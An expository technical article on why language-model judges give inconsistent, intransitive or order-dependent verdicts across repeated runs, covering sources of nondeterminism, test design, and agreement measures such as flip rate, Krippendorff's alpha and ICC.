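# Intransitivity and run-to-run inconsistency in language-model evaluation verdicts

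## What it means for a language-model judge to contradict itself

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges because no program can check an open-ended answer against a key, and human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and studied it systematically for the first time. They wanted a cheap substitute for people choosing between two chat assistants' replies.

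A judge is a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, because the same model behaves differently when either is changed. An item is one thing the judge is given to evaluate, such as a question with two fixed responses, and a verdict is what the judge returns for that item. A run is one complete pass over a set of items, and repeated runs use the same items with nothing deliberately changed.

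Verdicts come in two main forms. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two responses and the judge picks the better one, or calls a tie if the prompt allows ties. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains a single response and the judge gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, or a pass or fail. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this problem, but they note that it may miss small differences between two good answers, and they expected its scores to drift more when the judge model is replaced.

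### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards use both pairwise verdicts and pass-or-fail grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of model ability in which some components convert pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings (the chess system, which infers strength from wins and losses). In others, a model checks answers against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For one component, the company keeps a panel of three judges but samples only one to decide each comparison.

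Judges also supply training data. In the usual arrangement, described in *Grad2Reward* (2026), a judge reads a response and one criterion from a rubric, then returns "True" or "False". The model being trained gets a fixed reward for "True" and nothing for "False". Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward responses that earn rewards, so a stray verdict can affect the model's behavior as well as its place in a ranking. After training, developers also use judges to pick the best of several candidate replies to show a user.

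In evaluations of safety and policy, the criterion itself is open to dispute. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model answers matched requests from opposing political sides, and another model, in place of human raters, grades each pair of replies for even-handedness. Anthropic acknowledges there that political bias has no agreed definition.

### A verdict is one draw

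At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it picks one. A verdict is the result of such picks. For a judge that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recovers the underlying probability by adding up the weight on all tokens that spell "yes" and dividing by the combined weight on "yes" and "no":

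p(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

where q is the model's total probability for the tokens in question. Suppose the result is 0.7. About seven runs in ten will return "yes" and the other three "no", and each will look equally definite on the page. The printed word keeps one bit of the distribution and throws away the rest, including whether the call was close.

If the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, sampling affects the reasoning too. Each run samples a different line of argument, and by the last step the model may put nearly all its probability on one verdict, even though that verdict differs between runs. The probability at the final token then overstates the judge's certainty.

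*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) formally describes a judge trial as a random mapping from a fixed input to an output. The input consists of the question, the two responses, the prompt template and the settings, including the order of the responses. A careful evaluator wants to know the distribution of outputs for that input, but a single trial gives only one sample from it.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness" and don't consider it a cure. Their criticism applies most clearly to a fixed random seed, which replays the same draw, but temperature zero also hides how strongly a judge favors its verdict. A judge that leans 51 to 49 would give the same output every time, as would one that leans 99 to 1. In practice, Yagubyan notes, batching and rounding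 on a provider's servers can still change the result.

### Five contradictions on one item

In an invented example, a user writes that their father has early dementia, still drives, and refuses to give up the car keys, and asks whether to hide them. Response A recommends hiding the keys and telling him they are lost. Response B advises against deceiving him and suggests that his doctor raise the subject. Response C takes no side, lists some considerations, and gives a helpline number. The judge is prompted to pick the more morally acceptable response.

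A judge contradicts itself most plainly when it picks A over B in one run and B over A in another, with the same model, prompt and answer order. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) call a judge's agreement with itself across such runs "self-reliability". They distinguish it from agreement between different raters, which evaluators report far more often. Two judges can each give the same verdicts on every run yet disagree with each other on every item, and judges can also agree on a given run by chance.

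A second kind of contradiction appears when the evaluator swaps the order of the responses and the judge picks whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 found one assistant's answer more detailed and superior when it came first, then favoured the rival answer after the order was swapped. An order effect of this kind can be entirely repeatable, so rerunning the judge without swapping the responses would not reveal it.

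With three responses, the judge's verdicts can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A, so that no ranking fits them all. Each choice may look sensible alone. The judge may pick A over B because A gets an unsafe driver off the road, B over C because B is more practical, and C over A because C does not tell anybody to lie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a version with ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. This is a less serious contradiction than a full cycle, because two differences too small to register separately can add up to one that does.

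The judge may also contradict its own scores. For example, it may give A a 6 and B a 7 when it sees each response alone, then pick A when it sees them together. Wang and colleagues also count equal scores followed by a clear winner, and unequal scores followed by a tie. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to the coarseness of the scale, since responses of different quality can receive the same whole-number score. This explains the equal scores well, but rounding alone cannot reverse a ranking. A reversal needs another cause, such as random variation in the judge's output or a side-by-side format that brings out features the judge missed when it saw each response alone. Yagubyan describes a milder pattern, the "pairwise–pointwise gap", in which the choices look decisive although the average scores barely differ. A prompt that requires a winner can produce this gap, because the judge must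 pick one even when the responses are about equally good.

Finally, the provider updates the model. The prompt and responses are unchanged, but A's score falls from 6 to 4. Strictly speaking, this is a new judge, because the model is part of the judge. The contradiction arises when somebody plots the old and new scores on one line as if the same judge had produced them. It is hard to tell from outside the provider why the score changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares judges across one developer's successive releases, and warns that this is not a controlled experiment because several things may have changed between releases.

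These contradictions are hard to tell apart. Because each verdict is randomly sampled, what looks like one of the last four can actually be the first. If a verdict flips once after the answers are swapped, the new order may have caused the flip, or the judge may have been close to even on that item and would have flipped anyway. An evaluator needs repeated verdicts under each condition to know which.

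### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is whether a measurement repeats, and a reliable measurement can still lack validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers to multiplication problems, one correct and one incorrect, and its prompt says "worse" where it should say "better". A capable model follows the instruction and picks the incorrect answer every time. Its wrong verdicts are the same in every run, stay the same when the order of the responses is swapped, never form a cycle, and would probably stay the same with a different model. No test of self-contradiction will find the error, but checking a few of the multiplications will.

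*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives a less contrived case, a judge that always picks whichever response comes first. This judge is perfectly consistent when the test is repeated with the responses in the same order. The paper reports that some models in commercial use are highly repeatable judges with a severe bias toward one position.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two requirements for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it must change when an edit changes that quality. If the task is to spot scientific claims that go beyond their evidence, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not affect the verdict, but changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" should. They prove that performance on one requirement does not limit performance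 on the other. A judge that returns the same verdict for everything, which they compare to a thermometer welded to one reading, meets the first requirement perfectly and fails the second completely.

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B on a question with one right answer, and picks A in 70% of runs and B in the rest. At least 30% of its verdicts must be wrong, whichever response is better. The majority verdict over many runs could still be right on every such question. Run-to-run inconsistency therefore limits how far anyone can trust a single verdict, but it doesn't show how reliable the verdicts are when combined.

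### Criteria with no answer key

Somebody can look up the answer to a multiplication problem, but not to the example of the father's car keys. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish two reasons why it is hard to write an answer key for words like "harmful". The word is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because, even if we consider only emotional harm, reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether there is enough of it to count. A longer rubric reduces the ambiguity much more than the vagueness. A judge that must return a verdict resolves both, usually without indicating that the word was open to interpretation.

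Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that their judges agreed more on the safety of replies to violent or criminal requests than on replies giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. In those fields, one judge marked most replies unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all, while others marked them safe. The judges disagreed about policy, and rerunning them would not resolve that.

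The validity test that Chen and colleagues propose is also hard to apply to a contested criterion, because it needs people to agree on which edits should change the verdict, and that is what they dispute. Human labels are a weak substitute for an answer key. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, point out that annotators disagree on subjective questions and tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They test judges without labels, by checking whether verdicts stay the same when the answers swap places and whether they form a consistent ranking. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly establishes that the judge measures something consistently before comparing it with people.

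Self-contradiction matters more on contested criteria because it is one of the few faults an evaluator can establish without first deciding whose values count. For example, people may disagree about whether someone should hide a parent's car keys or whether doing so is a betrayal, but they can agree that a judge's verdict on two responses to that question should not depend on which response came first. They can also both object to a moderation system that removes a post on one run and leaves it up on the next, since no theory of harm supports deciding at random. Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are harder to classify as faults. A person who cares about safety, honesty and usefulness but has no fixed way to weigh them against each other might also form a cycle, and some would say this fairly reflects the problem.

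A judge can pass these checks and still pick a winner that its rubric does not determine. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rubric of four pass-or-fail criteria for answering "How can I get to campus?" One response names two options and mentions cost; the other picks a single option and keeps it short. If the first two criteria get 35% of the weight each and the other two get 15% each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so a judge that names a winner has added a premise of its own, which Pan, Xia and colleagues call "silent value completion".

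In a follow-up test, the prompt listed which response led on each of five criteria, so the judge had nothing to misread. The judge was to name a winner only if one response led on at least one criterion and trailed on none, return "equal" if the two matched on every criterion, and return "underdetermined" if each led on at least one. The prompt forbade deciding by majority of criteria. With step-by-step reasoning off, six open-weight models made no errors on the clear cases but still named winners in some cases where each response led on something. Every one of these unsupported choices that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped favored the response ahead on more criteria, as the forbidden majority rule would. An evaluator who followed good practice and kept only the order-stable verdicts would therefore have kept the choices that followed an undeclared standard. Models with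 reasoning on almost never broke the rule, but reasoning cannot determine how to weigh the criteria against each other if the rubric's author left that out.

Agreement among several judges does not show that their reading is correct either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every model converged on one reading of a contested principle, that might be more troubling than disagreement, because it would look like proof of a uniquely correct reading. They describe a content-policy pipeline in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and cases with conflicting verdicts go back to the people who wrote the policy. This is a sensible design for cases where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, but it will not flag cases where the judge reads "harmful" in the same disputable way every time.

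## Setting up a repeated-judgement test

The simplest contradiction to test for occurs when a judge gives different verdicts on identical input. The evaluator saves a set of items, runs the judge over them several times with nothing changed, and counts how often the verdicts differ. Keeping the conditions the same takes more care than counting, because responses, prompts, model versions and servers can all change without the evaluator noticing.

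### The procedure

The evaluator first saves the responses, here A and B from the example of the father's car keys, so that every run uses the same text. If the assistants wrote new answers for each run, a verdict might change only because the answers had changed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, saved the answers of ten models this way and put them to four judges, ten times each.

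Someone should also read the saved responses before using them. In Ayyagari's test, a length limit cut off roughly 13% of the answers on one benchmark. On another, the judge scored answers to follow-up requests such as "revise your previous answer" without seeing the earlier exchange. Its scores on those items varied about twice as much between runs, so some of that instability came from the items rather than the judge.

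Next the evaluator fixes the judge's exact model version, prompt, temperature, output limit and, for a reasoning model, limit on reasoning tokens. A provider's short name for a model can start pointing to a newer version, so it helps to record the version that the server reports with each reply. A provider can also change its servers without changing the version name, so all the runs should fall within a short period.

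In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) repeated their baseline some time after first collecting it. For one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the share of identical reruns that disagreed rose from 1.1% to 4.8%.

The third choice is the order of presentation. The evaluator can show A first in every run, which isolates run-to-run variation for that order. Alternatively, the evaluator can run one block for each order and count disagreements within each block separately. This balanced design takes twice as many runs but also shows whether order matters.

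Then the evaluator repeats the whole pass. Each call must start a new conversation, or the judge's context will include its previous verdict, which it may simply repeat.

Finally, the evaluator logs every raw output, along with the run number, the order, the time, the reported version and the reason the model stopped writing. Saving only the extracted verdicts is not enough, because the evaluator needs the raw text to redo the extraction if the code has a bug.

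Any disagreement that remains comes from the judge or from the servers that run it. This disagreement rate also serves as a baseline for other experiments. Weng and colleagues studied judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written safety policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". When they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, which would have made it look like the most sensitive of their four main judges. But 6.8% of its verdict pairs disagreed even when the inputs were identical. After subtracting that baseline, the average effect of rewording was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

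### Why identical requests get different verdicts

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the judge's probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.70 for "A" and 0.30 for "B". At T = 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 0.2 they become 0.99 and 0.01. Lowering the temperature makes the verdict repeat more often, although the raw scores, and so the model's underlying preference, have not changed.

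For a judge that reasons before its verdict, the chance of a verdict for A is a weighted average over the possible reasoning texts r:

P(A) = Σ_r P(r) × P(A | r)

Suppose half the judge's reasoning texts on the car keys open with the danger of an unsafe driver, and 95% of those end in a verdict for A. The other half open with the lie to the father, and only 15% of those end in A, so the judge picks A in 55% of runs overall. To see how much of the variation comes from the reasoning, an evaluator can save one reasoning text and sample only the verdict many times. If the verdicts vary much less than they do across full runs, the reasoning was the main source of the variation.

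At temperature zero there is no sampling, so the same request would always produce the same text if the arithmetic were exact. In practice the text often varies, and *CoRun* (2026) notes that it can do so even when the user also fixes the random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not help because the seed controls the random draws, and the remaining variation is in the computed numbers.

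Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because a computer could add in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and getting bit-for-bit identical results. The order changes because servers group requests into batches, and the batch size affects how the processor splits up the sums. The developer Willison (2025) quotes the post's main conclusion, that varying server load is the primary reason nearly all providers' outputs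 vary. A judge's verdict on the car keys can therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a standard installation of SGLang, a program for serving language models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems. They also found that variation can persist even if engineers rewrite each kernel (a small program that does one calculation on the processor) so that its order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. The serving software still chooses between kernels according to batch size, and two kernels that compute the same sum may round it differently.

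Sending requests one at a time does not remove the problem either. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, but the server could still reuse stored work from an earlier request with the same opening text. This technique, called prefix caching, changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. Every run of a repeated-judgement test sends the same prompt, so the first run may have to process all of it while later runs reuse most of it. The first verdict can then differ from the others because of caching rather than chance.

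Ayyagari lists two more possible causes. One is differences between generations of hardware. The other is the use of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks and may choose them partly based on what else is in the batch. Ayyagari treats all of these as hypotheses because customers cannot inspect a provider's servers.

These numerical differences are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks highest. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, rounding can decide between them, and the rest of the judge's reasoning may then change too. Longer reasoning contains more near-ties, but it may also let the judge finish an argument that makes its verdict more consistent. Ayyagari did not test which effect is stronger.

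### Removing the variation

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, both now offer modes that remove the numerical part by making a request's output independent of its batch. In tests by Xin and colleagues on two open-weight models, SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable output slowed its whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests that this is why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

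The overhead of making runs reproducible is falling. *CoRun* avoids special kernels for most operations by padding batches to a fixed shape. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the choice between them in advance, which brought the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard.

An evaluator who runs an open-weight judge on their own machines can turn on one of these modes. Customers of a commercial service usually can't, and can only adjust settings such as temperature. Many commercial models still accept a temperature of zero. In 2026, Weng and colleagues used that setting with GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Ayyagari used it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models.

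The rules differ by model, and a server may accept a setting but ignore it. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted a request for structured output but returned ordinary prose. A quick way to check temperature is to send the same open-ended prompt twenty times at zero and twenty times at one. If the replies vary equally in both batches, the setting probably does nothing.

Whether to remove run-to-run variation depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who will use the judge at temperature one should test it at temperature one, since a deterministic setup gives the same verdict every time, even when the comparison is close.

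### How the test goes wrong

Caching can make a judge look perfectly consistent. Some systems store whole replies and return the saved one when the same request arrives again, so ten runs contain one verdict and nine copies. Evaluation software may also do this on the evaluator's own computer. Two long explanations that match word for word are strong evidence of a cache at temperature one, but not at temperature zero, where the judge might have written the same thing twice.

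Ayyagari did nothing to prevent caching. The judges changed some verdicts, so the provider cannot have returned stored replies every time, but it may have done so sometimes. The measured disagreement is therefore a lower bound. Caching could also explain part of the large gap between the steadiest and least steady judges, if the provider cached one judge's replies more often than the other's.

The cleanest remedy is to turn the cache off, if there is a setting for it. Otherwise, an evaluator can add a random string to each prompt, but then the prompts are no longer identical, and even irrelevant text may change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to a safety policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Some of those changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, but most were from "safe" to "unsafe", a pattern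 that noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

**Shuffling the order between repeats.** Random order is sensible when the goal is a fair average. In a repeatability test it mixes two causes. Let a be the probability that the judge picks response A when A comes first, and b the probability when A comes second. With A always first, two runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and with A always second, 2b(1 − b). If the evaluator picks the order at random for each run, the probability of disagreement is the average of those two figures plus an extra term:

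(a − b)² / 2

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the disagreement is 18% in one order and 50% in the other, an average of 34%. Shuffling the order raises it to 42%. With shuffling, a judge that always picks the first response would show 50% disagreement, the same as choosing at random.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses across 50 repeats of each comparison, so the figures include any order effect. This complicates one of the paper's main findings. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers. If the temperature-zero runs were also in random order, as the main runs were, an order effect could produce the same result even if the servers added no variation. On one question the temperature-zero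 figure reached 50%, the same as for a judge that always picks the first response.

Ayyagari avoided this by using one fixed order in the main test. An 80-item pilot ran each order in its own block. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the disagreement between runs was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other. But the two models in the pilot differed clearly in strength, so the pilot could have missed an order effect on pairs closer in strength.

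**Missing verdicts.** The evaluator's code has to extract a verdict from the judge's output, and some outputs don't contain one. In the same pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were missing, against almost none of Claude Haiku's. Gemini sometimes reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens before giving a verdict. Ayyagari thinks it was stuck repeating itself, probably because the test allowed it very little reasoning. The main test forced every reply into a fixed structure, an explanation followed by a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie", and at least 99.8% of verdicts were usable. Forcing a structure can change how a model reasons, so the evaluator should treat the structure as part of the judge and keep it the same throughout.

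Ayyagari found no sign that the missing verdicts clustered on particular prompts. On harmful content they often do. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges and describe several ways in which verdicts disappeared:

- Some models, Llama 3.3 70B in particular, occasionally refused to judge harmful material.
- A provider's content filters blocked so many inputs that they had to drop three OpenAI models.
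- On jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning left several smaller models with usable output only 74% to 85% of the time.
- When told to choose between "similar" and "not_similar", some models answered "somewhat_similar".

The last of these is probably most common on close calls, where a judge is also most likely to be inconsistent. An evaluator who discards those replies would make the judge look more consistent than it is. Refusals could have the same effect in a test of moral acceptability if the judge declines to answer the hardest questions.

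It is safer to record a missing verdict as a separate outcome and show how much the missing verdicts could change the result. Weng and colleagues found that harmless rewording of the policy changed 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond the baseline, counting only the pairs they could read. About a fifth of the pairs had an unreadable verdict. The figure rose to 26.6% when they counted all of those pairs as changes, and it would fall to about 6% if all of them were counted as agreeing.

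### How many runs

Suppose the judge favors A with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that a majority of n runs also favors A, for odd n, is

P(majority for A) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs favor A. For three runs and p = 0.8, all three favor A with probability 0.512, and exactly two do with probability 0.384, which makes 0.896.

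| Runs | Judge favors A 80% of the time | Judge favors A 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

At 80%, seven runs are enough to recover the judge's usual verdict with 95% probability. At 55%, it takes about 270.

Yagubyan estimated how many runs are needed by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs on each question and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs matched about 90%, and eleven matched 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 runs for unstable questions, meaning those where at least a tenth of the runs departed from the usual verdict. But in its detailed results, 15 runs reach only 90% on those questions, and reaching 95% would take more than 50.

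The formula shows that the average of 11 is a poor guide to any single item, because it combines items with a clear lean, which need only a few runs, with items near an even split, which can need arbitrarily many. The estimate also comes from only 29 questions and two older models, with pairs of responses that Yagubyan chose to be close in quality. On the closest items, even the 50-run majority is unreliable. If the judge prefers one response 55% of the time, the majority of about 50 runs will favor the other response nearly a quarter of the time.

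Estimating the overall rate of disagreement across many items takes fewer runs per item than estimating a judge's consistency on one item. When Weng and colleagues doubled their baseline from three runs per item to six, the estimated rate moved by at most 0.4 percentage points for any judge. On a single item, a judge that picks one response 90% of the time will give the same verdict in all three runs 73% of the time, and in all ten runs 35% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published leaderboards, but notes that a response that loses all five could still have a true chance of winning as high as about 45%.

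A reasonable plan is to run every item five or ten times and then spend more runs on the items that split, as Yagubyan also suggests. This need not be expensive. Ayyagari's pilots cost about $33, and the full test, with four judges and ten runs of nearly everything, cost about $5,000. At some point it makes more sense to call an item undecided than to pay for another 200 runs to find out which verdict the judge gives more than half the time.

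More runs also cannot correct a judge that is wrong more often than right. If it picks the better response 45% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will pick it only 37% of the time. Voting cannot remove a preference for the first response if every run uses the same order, or an effect of the prompt's wording. Yagubyan compared two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, with 20 runs of each, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those cases may have been close and changed by chance, but a larger vote under either prompt would only show more reliably which verdict that prompt tends to produce.

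Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority "incorrect", which is misleading where there is no answer key. In the car keys example, a majority vote can show which answer the judge gives more often, but not whether that answer is right. It also reduces a 55–45 split to "A", so the evaluator should keep the counts.

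## Measuring how often a judge agrees with itself

Suppose the judge compares A and B, two responses about the father's car keys, ten times, with the responses in the same order each time. It picks A (hide the keys) eight times and B (do not deceive him) twice. The disagreement on this item is 20%, 35.6% or 100%, depending on the measure, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless the measure is defined.

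### Four measures for one item

The minority share is the proportion of runs that depart from the most common verdict. Here it is two runs in ten, or 20%.

The flip rate compares runs in pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them contain one verdict for A and one for B, so the flip rate is 16/45, or 35.6%. If n_k of the R runs return verdict k, the general formula is

flip rate = 1 − Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (R(R − 1))

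This estimates the chance that a second run would contradict the first, which is usually what a user of the judge wants to know.

The waver fraction is the share of items whose verdict changed at least once. The car keys item's verdict changed, so it counts as much as it would if the runs had split five to five.

Entropy measures how widely the verdicts spread over the available options:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

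where p_k is the share of runs that return verdict k. It is 0.72 bits for the 8–2 split. If the two dissenting runs had been one B and one tie, the minority share would still be 20%, but the entropy would rise to 0.92 bits.

| Ten runs | Minority share | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) | Wavered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 0% | 0% | 0 | No |
| 9 A, 1 B | 10% | 20.0% | 0.47 | Yes |
| 8 A, 2 B | 20% | 35.6% | 0.72 | Yes |
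| 5 A, 5 B | 50% | 55.6% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 4 A, 3 B, 3 ties | 60% | 73.3% | 1.57 | Yes |

The flip rate for an even split is above 50% because, for each run, five of the other nine have the opposite verdict. Over many sets of ten runs, a judge that picks A or B at random has an average flip rate of 50%.

Papers use the name "flip rate" for more than one of these measures. Ayyagari uses it for the share of disagreeing pairs, and Yagubyan uses it for the minority share. The chance that a rerun changes the verdict is the share of disagreeing pairs. Yagubyan reports an average minority share of 13.6% for two judges and interprets it as about one verdict in seven changing on a rerun. Converting the paper's question-by-question results to the share of disagreeing pairs gives about 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-4.1-mini, which is closer to one in five. These figures would be slightly higher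 if the dissenting runs on a question included both ties and votes for the other response.

Ayyagari counts a change from B to a tie as a full flip, the same as a change from B to A. This is reasonable for measuring whether the verdict changed, but an evaluator who cares about reversals should count them separately.

The number of runs affects the measures differently. If a judge picks A 95% of the time, the chance of seeing the verdict change is 14% with three runs, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty, so waver fractions can be compared only between tests with the same number of runs. The minority share also rises with more runs, because the evaluator decides which verdict is the minority after seeing the results. For a judge that picks at random between two responses, the minority share averages 25% with three runs, 38% with ten and 44% with fifty. The flip rate averages 50% in all three cases,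 so it is the best of the four measures for comparing studies.

An average flip rate doesn't show how the flips are distributed across items. An average of 5% could mean that one item in ten gets nearly evenly split verdicts and the rest never change, or that every item gets its less common verdict in about one run in 40. The waver fraction distinguishes these cases because the average flip rate is the waver fraction multiplied by the flip rate on the wavering items.

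More runs also do little to reduce the uncertainty from having few items. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times but had only 29 questions, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's average minority share is 7.7% to 19.4%. To calculate such an interval, the evaluator should resample whole items, because the 45 pairs from ten runs on one item are not independent.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

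A judge that marks 95% of replies "safe" at random will agree with itself on about 90.5% of repeats (0.95² + 0.05²), whatever the replies contain. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this arithmetic to show that 90% agreement can sound high and still be slightly worse than chance. They prefer Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that researchers also use for agreement between human raters:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

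When the verdicts have no natural order, the observed disagreement is the flip rate. The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item, would differ. An alpha of 1 means the judge always gives the same item the same verdict. An alpha of 0 means two verdicts on the same item agree no more often than two verdicts on different items.

For the same flip rate, alpha can vary widely with the mix of verdicts. Suppose the flip rate is 5%. If half the verdicts are "safe" and half are "unsafe", the expected disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.90. If 97% of the verdicts are "safe", the expected disagreement is 5.8% and alpha is 0.14.

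Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme example when they had judges assess the same replies in six languages. When judging whether replies to requests for advice were refusals, the model Command A gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, and its alpha could not be calculated because the expected disagreement was zero. Almost none of the replies were refusals. The researchers conclude that raw agreement was high because one label was so common, which does not show that the judge is reliable. The low alpha does not show that the judge is unreliable, since so few refusals gave almost no chance to test it. Reporting raw agreement, alpha and the share of each label lets a reader see this.

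For pairwise verdicts, alpha also depends on how the evaluator assigns the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". Suppose a strong system wins 95% of verdicts against a weak one, and the flip rate is 4%. If the strong system is always A, the expected disagreement is 9.5% and alpha is 0.58. If the evaluator instead assigns the labels at random once for each item, the expected disagreement rises to 50% and alpha to 0.92, although the judge's preferences are the same. Evaluators who report alpha for pairwise judging therefore need to explain how they assigned the labels.

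An ordinal version of alpha also accounts for the size of a disagreement. On a 1-to-5 scale, it gives a change from 4 to 5 less weight than a change from 1 to 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this version for scores and for choices that include a tie, which they treat as falling between the two responses.

### Coefficients based on variance

For numerical scores, a common choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

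ICC = item variance / (item variance + run-to-run variance)

Yagubyan had two judges score each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Scores typically differed from the average for their question by about 0.6 points, so if one response gets a single score of 8 and another a single score of 9, that is weak evidence that they differ in quality. The 0.6 may be somewhat high because it comes from pooled results, which may have counted differences between the two judges as noise. Noise makes up 44.7% of the variance in those results, more than either judge's ICC implies.

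The ICC measures noise relative to the differences between responses, so it depends on which responses are judged. Noise of 0.6 points matters a great deal when responses differ by 0.7 points but very little when they differ by 5. Yagubyan chose strong answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the items' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the ICC is 0.58. With the same noise and a more mixed set of responses, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2, it would be 0.92.

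Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use a third coefficient, McDonald's omega. If the errors in different runs are independent, it is

ω = (Σλ_i)² / ((Σλ_i)² + Σθ_i)

where λ_i is how strongly run i follows the signal that all the runs share, and θ_i is the variance of that run's own noise. Unlike simpler coefficients, omega allows some runs to follow the signal more closely than others. This is useful when the "runs" are differently worded prompts. Identical reruns are interchangeable, so there the extra flexibility adds little.

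Omega also describes the combined result of all the runs. When all runs are equally good, n runs that each have reliability ρ give

ω = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred runs with a reliability of just 0.10 each would have a combined omega of 0.92, which isn't comparable to an ICC for a single run.

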